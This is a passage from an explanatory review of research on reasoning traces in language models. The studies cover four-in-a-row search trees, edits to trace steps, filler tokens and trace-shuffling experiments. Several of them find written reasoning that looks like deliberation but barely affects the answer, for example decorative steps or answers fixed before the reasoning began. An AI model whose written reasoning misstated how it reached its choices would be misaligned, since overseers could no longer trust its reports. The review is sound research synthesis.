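Chen and colleagues built such trees for models playing four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Suppose a model writes that it could play at (2,4), and the opponent might then reply at (1,3) or (2,2), or that it could play at (0,3) instead. The tree has two first-level branches, (2,4) and (0,3), with the two replies below (2,4). A node's depth is its number of moves from the current board, so the replies are at depth 2.

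GPT-5 built the trees from the traces, with instructions to include only moves the player had explicitly considered. Collecting every coordinate in the text would overcount these moves, because models also name squares when they describe the board. A program that did this found about 18 coordinates per trace, while a human reader found about six considered moves.

To check GPT-5's work, an annotator drew trees by hand for 140 traces. Chen and colleagues compared each pair of trees with the formula

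similarity = 1 − (changes needed to turn one tree into the other) / (size of the larger tree).

The average was 0.956, and the two trees were identical for 75% of the traces. GPT-5 recovered 97% of the moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4. It added wrong nodes about as often as it missed real ones, so it did not make the trees systematically shallower.

Most problems have no opponent, and the solver often returns to earlier work. For these problems, *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a model's reasoning as a tree of partial solutions and a record of the order in which the model visits them. It classifies each move between partial solutions as calculation, checking or backtracking. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted both the tree and the order of visits. On 82 traces with known trees, the similarity between the extracted and known versions was 0.943. But Gemini had also written those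 traces from the trees before people corrected them, so they may have been unusually easy for it to read. On a set of competition mathematics problems, human judges accepted about 80% of Gemini's first attempts at extraction.

### What the trees leave out

A recovered tree contains only what the model wrote. If the model rejects a move in its activations without writing it down, the tree has no branch for that move. The model may also have chosen a move before writing it down, and the tree will still show that move as a candidate.

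The companies behind many leading models release only summaries of the models' reasoning traces, and summaries omit failed attempts. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, measured how much an incomplete trace can hide. They used GPT-5 to sort the sentences that 15 models wrote on 100 mathematics problems into eight types, such as exploring, calculating and verifying. DeepSeek-R1, whose full trace is public, spent 9.2% of its tokens on exploration. Only the final response was visible for OpenAI's o3-mini, and exploration made up 1.0% of its tokens, about the same as for models with no reasoning training. A search tree built from that response would make o3-mini look as if it hardly explored.

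The judging model also makes mistakes, and comparing it with a single human annotator doesn't show how serious they are, since two people might disagree just as much. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two people and seven language models convert the same 50 transcripts of human speech into search graphs. Every model agreed with the people less than the people agreed with each other, but the best models came close. Using a model also avoided coding about 5,000 transcripts by hand, which would have taken some 816 hours.

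### Wide and shallow trees

Chen and colleagues ran a tournament among 27 models, counting different effort settings of the same model separately. Each pair played four games. The researchers could read full traces for 14 of the models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2, which gave them 9,696 traces. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also played, but only summaries of their reasoning were available.

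Models with larger trees won more often. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b played at medium and high reasoning effort with the same weights, and at high effort its trees were larger and it won more often. The extra reasoning probably helped, but we can't tell from this comparison which part of it did.

The trees were shallow. Chen and colleagues measured the depth of the longest line in each tree, and the models' averages ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves. A depth of 1 means the model compared its own possible moves without writing down any reply. The 140 traces with hand-drawn trees contained 800 candidate first moves, 186 replies and 164 deeper moves.

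Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate, but depth did not once breadth was taken into account. The comparison cannot rule out a benefit from depth, because it covered 14 models whose breadth and depth rose together and which differed in many other ways.

### Four formulas for predicting a move

The shape of a tree does not show whether the model used it. Chen and colleagues therefore asked which way of combining the information in a tree best predicts the move the model made. They first defined a score *h*(*s*) for any board position *s*. It counts patterns that could still become four in a row, such as two or three pieces in an open line, adds something for pieces near the centre, and subtracts the same counts for the opponent. They then compared four formulas for the value of a first move:

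- The no-tree formula ignores the trace and scores the position after every legal move.
- The myopic formula scores the position after each first move in the tree and ignores everything below it.
- The full-tree formula scores only the ends of the written lines and carries those scores back by minimax. At each of the opponent's turns it takes the lowest score, because the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the model, and at each of the model's own turns it takes the highest.
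- The discount formula mixes a position's own score with the score carried back from below, using a weight γ between 0 and 1.

An invented example shows how they differ. A model considers moves A and B. The position after A scores 3, and the two replies the model writes down lead to positions that score 2 and −4. The position after B scores 1, and the two replies lead to positions that score 0 and 2. A third legal move, C, would score 4, but the model never mentions it.

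| Formula | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Favoured move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-tree | 3 | 1 | 4 | C |
| Myopic | 3 | 1 | not in the tree | A |
| Full-tree | −4 | 0 | not in the tree | B |
| Discount | 3 − 7γ | 1 − γ | not in the tree | A if γ is below 1/3, B if above |

Each formula then turns values into probabilities. If *V*(*i*) is the value of move *i*, the model chooses it with probability

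*P*(*i*) = exp *V*(*i*) / Σⱼ exp *V*(*j*).

In the example, the myopic formula gives A a probability of 88% and the full-tree formula gives it 2%, so if a model plays A, that is strong evidence for the myopic formula over the full-tree one. Chen and colleagues fitted the weights in *h* separately for each model and formula, choosing the weights that made the observed moves most probable.

They could do this for 13 of the 14 models, and the myopic formula predicted the moves of all 13 better than the full-tree formula did. On turns where the two formulas disagreed and one was right, it was the myopic formula 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. The myopic formula's advantage over the no-tree formula was largest for models that considered few moves, whose main decision seems to be which moves to consider at all.

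To check the method, Chen and colleagues simulated players that followed either the myopic or the full-tree formula, then fitted both formulas to the players' moves. For 12 of the 13 models, the fit identified the correct formula whichever one the simulated player followed. The method can therefore distinguish a myopic player from a full-tree player if the player follows one of these two formulas.

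### Removing parts of the trace

The formulas only establish a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also edited the traces of three models. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. The researchers deleted some paragraphs, gave the shortened trace back to the model and recorded whether its move changed. They always deleted the paragraphs that announced the final decision, since the model could otherwise repeat it. Deleting only those paragraphs changed at most 2.1% of moves.

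The next table shows, for each of the three models, the share of moves that changed after further deletions. For comparison, the last column shows the share that changed when the same edits were applied to the largest branch the model had not chosen.

| Edit | Branch of the chosen move | Largest other branch |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Restore paragraphs about first moves only | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
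| Also restore paragraphs about replies only | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

The text about the chosen move matters, since deleting it often changed the model's choice, while deleting text about another move almost never did. Once the model could read the shallow paragraphs again, the deeper ones made little difference to its choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep lookahead but do not act on it.

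### Other explanations for the myopic result

The score *h* already contains some lookahead, because it counts patterns such as three opposing pieces in an open line, which let the opponent win next move. A model that found this threat by imagining the opponent's reply would therefore make the choice that the myopic formula predicts. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general score, which counts every combination of the two players' pieces in each line of four squares and learns a weight for each. The myopic formula still fitted better for all 13 models, but γ was no longer near zero for three of them. It was 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.44 for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort. In the example above, a weight of 0.44 is enough to change the choice from A to B, so gpt-oss-120b at medium effort may make some use of what it finds deeper in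 the tree.

The full-tree formula may also poorly describe a model that does use its lookahead. Models write down only some of the possible replies, and they probably write most about the move they favour. Suppose two moves lead to positions that each score 2, and the model examines a reply only to the move it favours. That reply adds an opposing piece to the board, which might lower the score to 1, so the formula would rank the other move higher. The fitted score weights the threats of the player about to move differently, which may offset some of this effect. The tree also omits what the model concluded about each line. If the model wrote "they block and I am still fine", the formula would include the block but use its own score for the position instead of the model's assessment.

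Verdicts also make the deletion experiment harder to interpret. A paragraph counted as shallow if the only moves it simulated were the model's own first moves. The sentence "So (2,4) is the strongest option" meets this test even if the model reached that opinion by looking four moves ahead. Restoring the shallow paragraphs could therefore restore the result of the deep analysis without its steps. The "deeper" paragraphs that Chen and colleagues restored discussed only the opponent's replies, and they never restored paragraphs that followed a line through several moves. Restoring one sentence that names the chosen move without evaluating it would show how much of the effect comes from naming the move alone.

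A model might also recompute what the researchers removed. It had little room to do so in writing, because they closed the reasoning section and allowed only 64 more tokens for the answer. But it could have done so inside the network, using the opening paragraphs about the board and its threats, which the researchers left in the trace. That would explain why 40 to 68% of moves stayed the same after the researchers deleted everything the model had written about them.

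If the models do ignore their deeper analysis, it may be because that analysis is unreliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned not to rely on its predictions of the board several moves ahead. If it updates the board correctly 90% of the time, a line of four moves is free of errors only 66% of the time. A player that relied on such lines might do worse than one that judged the position after its first move.

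Finally, the evidence comes from 2025 models playing one game, four-in-a-row, on a small board where many dangers are visible as patterns. A myopic player would do badly in Sokoban, where the effect of a bad push may show only many moves later. There is good evidence that the models' choices in four-in-a-row depended mostly on which moves they considered and on a quick evaluation of each. There is weaker evidence that the deeper analysis had no influence, and we can infer little from these results about what stronger models do on harder problems.

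### Comparing the trees with human search

Chen and colleagues contrast the models' depth of 1.0 to 3.5 moves with a human depth of 4 to 6 in the same game. The human figure comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023). These researchers had no traces to read, so they fitted a search program to people's moves and measured the length of the best line in the tree it built. The program also predicted how long people took to move and which squares they looked at, which supports the idea that people search in a similar way.

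The estimate of how deeply people search is less certain. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that it exceeds what players reported about their own thinking, and that it falls if the program stops searching once its decision is unlikely to change. They also expect people to plan later moves only loosely. A person who wrote down every move they had clearly in mind might produce a tree not much deeper than a language model's.

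Planning depth is also not the main difference between weak and strong human players in their data. Participants gained about 90 rating points over five sessions. According to the fitted program, 46 of these came from overlooking fewer features of the board and 36 from deeper planning.

People who are new to a game search much less. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 302 people play board games they had never played before. They compared a program that looks one move ahead with one that searches about five moves deep. The one-move program, which considers how much a move helps the player or blocks the opponent, fitted people's choices best in 37 of 41 games. This program closely resembles the myopic formula, so the models in Chen's tournament chose their moves much as human beginners do. Towards the end of a game, when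 fewer moves are left to consider, deeper programs fitted people's choices about as well.

Recordings of people thinking aloud are a closer match to a reasoning trace. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people playing it and turned 4,947 attempts into graphs, where each node is a set of remaining numbers and each link is a calculation. Thinking aloud slowed people down from 118 to 125 seconds per problem but did not noticeably change which problems they found hard.

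People tried more calculations on the problems they failed to solve than on those they solved. A long search with many abandoned attempts is therefore not a sign of good reasoning in people, and there is no reason to treat it as one in a model. People stated a subgoal, such as making a 12 and a 2 to multiply together, in only 9% of attempts. Working backwards in this way can save a lot of search, but it adds few branches to a search tree.

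### Measuring whether exploration is systematic

Some measures of exploration do not depend on how the model reaches its final choice. For Zeng and colleagues' measures, take the Game of 24 with the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12. Suppose a trace contains three attempts:

1. 11 + 11 = 22, then 22 − 3 = 19, then 19 + 12 = 31.
2. Back to 22, then 12 / 3 = 4, then 22 + 4 = 26.
3. Back to the start, then 11 / 11 = 1, then 3 − 1 = 2, then 2 × 12 = 24.

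The solution count is 3 and the success rate is 1/3. *Jump distance* is the average number of links in the tree between the end of one attempt and the end of the next. The first two attempts share the step to 22, so their ends are four links apart. The third shares nothing with the second, so their ends are six links apart, and the average is 5. Jump distance is longer when a model keeps starting afresh than when it only varies its last step. Two other measures are the number of attempts made after the first correct one and the share of traces in which the model reaches the same finished attempt twice.

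DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini Beta, a small reasoning model from xAI, solved about equally many problems. DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and varied them more from one to the next, while a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded. Reasoning models also did better than the ordinary models they were built from. Their individual attempts were no more likely to be right, but they made more attempts, and more varied ones. This is real exploration, but it is more like generating and testing guesses than a search in which each failure narrows the options. All the models sometimes repeated a failed attempt.

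Zeng and colleagues generated three answers per problem and kept the one whose trace had the longest jump distance. This raised accuracy to 82% for QwQ-32B and 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, compared with 76% and 77% for a majority vote. But jump distance hardly mattered on the competition mathematics problems.

Lu and colleagues set a stricter standard for systematic exploration, which requires every step to be necessary. A step is unnecessary if it can be deleted, alone or with others, and the remaining trace is still legal and reaches as many solutions and dead ends as before. In one trace that fails this test, a model playing the Game of 24 with 12, 13, 2 and 8 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). In another, a model alternated between two failing expressions about 90 times and ran out of tokens.

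The standard is too strict about checks. It classes checking an earlier result as unnecessary because doing so reaches nothing new, but a solver that makes arithmetic mistakes has good reason to check. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by recording checks separately.

Lu and colleagues had reasoning models write each step in a fixed format that a program can verify, so they didn't need another model to judge the steps. The errors included skipping some of the options, backtracking to the wrong point, continuing from an outdated state and giving a conclusion that contradicts the trace. They also had six models from early 2025 list every distinct ordering of a set of items, some of them identical. As the number of orderings grew, each model found a smaller share of them, including OpenAI's o3 as well as the smaller models. High coverage is hard to reach without searching, because a model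 can guess one solution by luck but not thousands. However, the decline may partly reflect the difficulty of writing very long lists, and newer models may start to decline at larger totals.

### Do apparent changes of mind help?

The most obvious sign of search in a trace is a sentence such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces, mainly from a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights that they trained with reinforcement learning. Only 6.3% of the traces contained both such a cue and a change of strategy, as judged by GPT-4o.

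On mathematics problems, answers were correct less often after such a change.

| Model | Correct without a change of strategy | Correct with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 33.8% |

On cryptic crosswords the difference was reversed for the small Qwen model, which got 20.1% correct after a change and 9.6% without one. It solved almost none of the sliding-block puzzles in either case.

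These figures do not show that changing strategy does harm. A conventional solver backtracks most on the hardest problems, so its failures contain more backtracking than its successes, even though the solver would fail more often without backtracking. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem being solved, the gap for the small Qwen model on mathematics shrank from 18 points to 8. The crossword advantage shrank to 3 points and was compatible with no effect. Even on the same problem, a model is more likely to reconsider after a bad start, which could explain some of the remaining gap. To isolate the effect of changing strategy, researchers would have to stop a trace just before the change and compare continuations in which the model does and does not change strategy.

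In a related experiment, the researchers took a finished answer, added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and some encouragement to think step by step, and had the model answer again. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. So the model could often improve on its first answer, even though it rarely reconsidered usefully by itself. But a second attempt also uses more computation, so without a comparison that adds neutral text, we can't attribute the gain to the instruction to reconsider.

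These small models received at most 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, far less than a commercial reasoning model. The study also covers DeepSeek-R1, but gives inconsistent figures for how often it changed strategy: at most 0.25% of traces in one place and about 5% in another. The results are therefore a reason not to treat "wait" as evidence of successful search, but they don't establish how often leading models correct themselves.

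### Organised exploration and its vocabulary

A model can copy the outward form of search without getting better at it. Zeng and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces as examples in the prompt. With more examples, their pattern of calculating, checking and backtracking grew steadily closer to DeepSeek-R1's, but their accuracy did not consistently improve, and the way they divided up problems did not become more like DeepSeek-R1's. The number of branches, the depth of the longest line and the frequency of backtracking are therefore weak evidence of search ability by themselves, because a model can raise all of them by imitation.

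A model's response to a failure is more informative. In the five-entity puzzle, the dead end at E5 came from the values given to E1 and E2. A model that keeps track of its search will revise one of them and never repeat that combination. If the model has learned only the vocabulary of search, it might write "wait, that fails", change E3 instead, and reach the same contradiction. Both traces contain a dead end, a backtrack and a new branch, so they look the same in a tree that records only shape. The researcher has to check which choice the model revised and whether that choice contributed to the failure.

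Avoiding repetition is good evidence only when the search is long enough. A model that picked at random among ten options would make five attempts without a repeat 30% of the time, but ten attempts only about once in 2,800. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly compared people with a program that chose legal calculations at random and explored as many as each person had. People's sequences of two or three calculations resembled one another far more than the program's did, which shows that people followed shared strategies. Similar random baselines would help researchers judge language models' search trees.

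Li and colleagues also found that in correct solutions, models more often followed an exploratory sentence by taking stock or analysing the problem again, whereas in incorrect ones they more often went straight on with the calculation or stopped. We would expect this if the correct solutions used what the exploration turned up, although easier problems could produce the same pattern.

A model's written reasoning can form an orderly search tree that has no effect on its answer. To test this in four-in-a-row, researchers could delete something the model discovered late in its reasoning, along with every judgment based on it, and see whether the model returns to the move it first preferred. Chen and colleagues found almost no changes when they deleted the largest rejected branch, but they did so whether or not the branch contained such a discovery, so their result does not settle the question.

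## What happens when the written reasoning is changed

Researchers can test whether a trace contributes to an answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes too. In the five-entity puzzle, for example, they could replace the written dead end at E5 with "this works" and see whether the model keeps V5 for E2 instead of changing it to V1.

Researchers have tried five kinds of change, and each tests something different.

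| Change | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and demand an answer | Whether the model can already give its final answer | The model may guess correctly, or do badly because the interruption is unnatural |
| Delete steps from a finished trace | Whether the model needs to read those steps to answer | Other steps may repeat their content, and the solution may still be in the text |
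| Insert an error | Whether later steps follow what the text states | The model may repair the error or work around it |
| Correct an error | Whether the error caused the wrong answer | The correction may give the model information it had not worked out |
| Train on altered traces | Whether a model can learn the task without meaningful steps | The new model may use a different method from one trained on ordinary traces |

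### Cutting the trace short

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every sentence of their reasoning. They closed the reasoning section, supplied the first characters of an answer and recorded what the model wrote next. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model.

In one study, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at some point on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. How often the answer changed varied widely by task. When the model had to pick a tool from a list, its answer stayed the same from before the first sentence of reasoning to the end in 98% of cases. On mathematics problems with numeric answers, this happened in 19% of cases, and in only 8% for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. Making Qwen3-4B answer without reasoning lowered its accuracy by 15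 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on the mathematics problems.

The text after the answer last changed may also have been useful. A solver might find a solution and then check it, keeping the answer only because the check succeeded. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, 16% of the reasoning came after the last change, or 33% once Datta and colleagues had filtered out brief flips in the answer.

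Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar difference between easy and hard questions in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They compared forced answers with the judgments of a second language model, which read the trace so far and judged whether it had reached a conclusion. On a general-knowledge test that mostly needs recall, forced answers matched the final answer from early on, well before the second model could identify that answer from the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both started near chance and improved together. The contrast between the two tests was sharp for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

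In one trace from the easy test, DeepSeek-R1 probably did not search for its answer, although it appeared to. The question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. But before the reasoning began, a probe trained on its activations gave the model's final answer a probability above 90%, and that probability did not change during the reasoning.

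Other traces contained real revisions. On a question about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards an answer that fits Python 2. At the 38th step it turned to the differences in Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Traces in which the probe stayed above 90% throughout contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and backtracks per step as other traces. Written backtracking is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but poor evidence that the written words caused the change of mind, because Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between written reconsiderations and shifts in the probe. In DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts on the easy test but not on the hard one, while in gpt-oss-120b they seemed to come first.

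On Hou and Tang's puzzles, as on the harder questions, the models committed to a solution gradually over much of the trace.

### Altering one step at a time

Cutting a trace shows when the answer settles, but not which steps settled it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore scored each step separately. They made small random changes to the numbers in a step and measured how much this affected the probability of the model's original answer if it had to answer right after that step. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. If *y* is the original answer, *s* the step, *C* the earlier steps, and a prime marks an altered version, the score is

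½ ( |P(*y* | *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*, *s*′)| + |P(*y* | *C*′, *s*) − P(*y* | *C*′, *s*′)| ).

The second half of the formula accounts for repetition in traces. Suppose a model calculates a value and later checks it. If the calculation is intact, corrupting the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.98 to 0.97. But if the calculation is corrupted, a correct check might raise that probability from 0.10 to 0.60. The check then scores ½ (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26, even though deleting it from the original trace would have changed almost nothing.

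On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, two larger open models. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. Removing the highest-scoring steps lowered accuracy quickly, which is evidence that some of the text matters a great deal.

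A low score does not mean that the model could have found the solution without writing the step. After a depth-first search program solves a puzzle, someone could delete every failed branch from its log and still read the solution from what remains, even though the program found it by working through those failures. The pruned four-in-a-row traces have the same limitation. The score also depends on an answer given immediately after the step, so it can miss the value of a dead end that barely raises the probability of the right answer at that point but sends the model in a better direction. The edits change numbers, so they suit calculations better than a sentence such as "try working backwards instead".

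In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own pruned traces and then having it reason from the beginning on new problems. Its traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens on average, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. So about a third of the text was unnecessary even for finding the solution, at least on problems the model usually gets right.

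### Errors that the model repairs

*Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that ignores an inserted error may still have been using the step that was changed. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400, then 30, then 5, so it contains the line "511 + 30 = 541". They changed a digit, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model went on to write 641.

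Across five such steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. At a late step, where it only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the original total the rest of the time. Kang, Musker and colleagues take this to mean that the model had determined its answer independently of the trace in at least half the cases. But the terms of the last addition were still in the text, so the model could instead have added them again.

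The researchers then let the model continue freely after the edit and labelled 60 continuations by hand.

| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right total anyway | 13.3% |
| Added an unnecessary step that led back to the right total | 10.0% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong total | 3.3% |

The model nearly always got the sum right after a line of the trace was altered, and most of its continuations contain a written correction, which suggests that it processed the altered line closely. A tester who looked only at final answers would miss these corrections and might conclude that the trace was irrelevant.

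Further tests suggest that editing the text changes how the model reaches its answer. Instead of changing the text, the researchers replaced activations at one layer at a time. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly made the model follow the altered number, while earlier and later ones mostly left the original result in place. When the researchers forced the model to keep the attention pattern it uses on unedited sums, it followed the altered number more often. So the model may rely on a step in normal use but switch to other information once the step contains a mistake. Similarly, if someone changes "contradiction" to "this works" in the reasoning for a puzzle, the model may just check the constraint again.

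### Correcting and corrupting the checks

The clearest evidence that the content of the written reasoning matters comes from a task where the models' own checks seem useful. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adapts the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The two gpt-oss models solved around 95% of the problems at high reasoning effort.

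The traces contained six dominant patterns of reasoning, including systematic search, human-like strategic problem solving, and analogy identification, in which a model relates the task to something familiar. A single model can therefore write in several styles on one task, and whether it "searches" may depend on the passage.

The researchers then focused on the strategic passages and the points where the model checks its own work. They corrected some checks that the model had got wrong and corrupted others that it had got right, which affected the accuracy of the final solution. They also traced the checking to a small number of experts, sub-networks that a layer switches on selectively, and found that combining these experts' outputs can make the model start checking.

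This is direct causal evidence against the view that the words are only filler. It is less direct evidence about search, because the edits targeted verification within strategic passages rather than passages of systematic search. A model that proposes a good plan from experience and checks it once would also do worse if that check were corrupted, as the mixed account of heuristics and brief checks predicts.

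Zhao and colleagues found that a model can write a correct verification and still give a wrong answer based on earlier mistakes. They corrected the answer in up to about 51% of these cases by shifting the activations on the verification steps in a direction associated with high-scoring steps. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) reports that in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the answer tokens attend strongly to the reasoning, often to words that express reflection. But attention to a word does not establish that the word changed the answer.

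### Training on traces from other problems

All the experiments so far edit the traces of a trained model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) changed the training text instead, using the same maze task and A* traces as in the group's work on trace length. They trained one network on mazes with their own traces. They trained a second on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with the trace from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the maze in the prompt. They trained a third on the paths alone.

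| Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Cave-like mazes with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

The shuffled traces worked at least as well as the correct ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy on the familiar mazes to 89.6% for the network trained on correct traces and 99.5% for the one trained on shuffled traces. In another pair of networks, trained on a different kind of maze, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the network trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its traces that were valid A* searches fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

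Mixing a small share of shuffled traces with correct ones lowered accuracy, but as the share grew past a certain point, accuracy rose again and eventually matched or exceeded the level with correct traces only. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness.

A network trained on shuffled traces cannot get the path from the trace it writes, because that trace describes a different maze. It has to work out the path in its activations, perhaps during the many extra forward passes it makes while writing the trace. Training on search records might also have taught it something general about grids. Comparing it with a network trained with meaningless text of the same length in place of the traces could separate these explanations, but the comparison with a network trained on paths alone cannot.

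We can conclude less about the network that learned from correct traces, because two networks can reach similar accuracy by different methods. On familiar mazes, 97.7% of its correct answers came with a fully valid trace, but the experiment did not alter those traces to see whether the path changed. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need not have a meaning that people can interpret, not that they never do. They also found, in a related run, that the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones, while accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%.

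### Dots instead of words

A more extreme change is to replace the written reasoning with filler tokens, which have no content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), small networks learned to solve problems with a string of dots in place of written steps. But when the training data mixed dots with worked steps tailored to each problem, the dots gave no benefit on inputs of length 12 and 14. One network scored above 95% at length 10, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so most of the dots added little.

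Large models now gain a little from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), placing a count of 50 numbers before the answer raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% on questions that require recalling two facts and adding them. DeepSeek V3 improved from 21.1% to 24.1% with 50 dots, and from 61% to 70% on a two-step question about the position of a letter. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on the question once they have read it.

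Dots are poorly suited to trial and error, however. A dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so unlike a written word, it carries no result back to the first layer. Later passes can read the activations at each dot, which lets the network do more computations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the number of successive steps. Filler could therefore help a model compare a few options at once, but it could not replace a long written search in which each attempt depends on how the last one failed.

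### Marking the search tree

If a model searches in its trace, the way it records the search should affect its performance. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) tested this in *LinTree* on Blocks World, Sokoban and routes through a grid with obstacles. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to write out a search and then a plan. At each step the model records an action and the state it leads to. When it abandons a branch, it does not record which earlier state it returns to.

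They compared this model with a conventional search program that keeps track of the tree itself and uses a scoring rule learned by the same language model. The rule takes only the current state, a possible action and the goal as input. In the written search, the model has more information because it can read everything it has tried. Another version of the written search numbers each state and identifies the state each step starts from. The figures in brackets in the table are the average number of states each method explored.

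| Task | Program with learned rule | Written search, unmarked | Written search, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 99.8% (8.6) | 97.3% (8.3) | 100% (7.3) |
| Grid routes | 100% (17.0) | 94.9% (14.8) | 100% (14.3) |
| Sokoban | 99.1% (64.1) | 85.9% (63.5) | 89.6% (52.8) |

The unmarked search, which could use the whole history, explored slightly fewer states than the rule that uses only the current state, but it solved fewer problems on all three tasks. Marking the tree led to fewer states explored and more problems solved on every task. The remaining gap on Sokoban is partly unfair to the language model, because the program is given the exact result of every move, while the model has to work it out. When the researchers blocked illegal moves, the marked search solved 98.9% of the Sokoban problems.

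Most failures of the unmarked search came at the last stage, when the model wrote out its plan. In 94% of its failures on grid routes and 71% on Sokoban, the states it had visited already contained a complete route to the goal, but the model failed to keep track of which step led where and wrote a wrong plan. Counting those cases as successful searches would raise its success rates to about 99.7% on grid routes and 96% on Sokoban.

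These results come from one small model trained on three well-defined tasks, and they show the effects of training, not of editing a search in progress. They are still good evidence that this model uses the text it writes, since its performance improved with a number that only identifies an earlier state.

### Why the results differ

The maze and *LinTree* experiments both teach small models to write out a best-first search, but the content of the trace appeared irrelevant in the maze experiments and useful in *LinTree*. A likely reason is the difference in rewards. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded correct answers whatever the trace contained, and the traces came to follow the algorithm less closely. Kang, Teh and Lee rewarded an answer only if the search before it was also valid. Commercial reasoning models mostly learn from the answer alone. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University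 and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful traces.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Models often settle on an answer early when they can recall it, and depend more on the written reasoning when the answer requires several steps. The same question can be easy for one model and hard for another. On the general-knowledge test, Boppana and colleagues used a probe that could read DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations almost at once. For the smallest model trained on R1's output, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace.

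Zhao and colleagues found fewer low-scoring steps in larger models, although the finding by Boppana and colleagues might suggest that larger models write more dispensable text. The two studies used different questions, and Boppana and colleagues measured when the answer became readable, while Zhao and colleagues measured how far changing a number moved the answer. A model can have a likely answer early and still respond to text that contradicts it, as gpt-oss-20b did with its sums.

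None of these experiments covers the strongest commercial models, whose makers do not release the full traces. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative results from small open models may not apply to these stronger models.

### Reliance on the text and reliance on search

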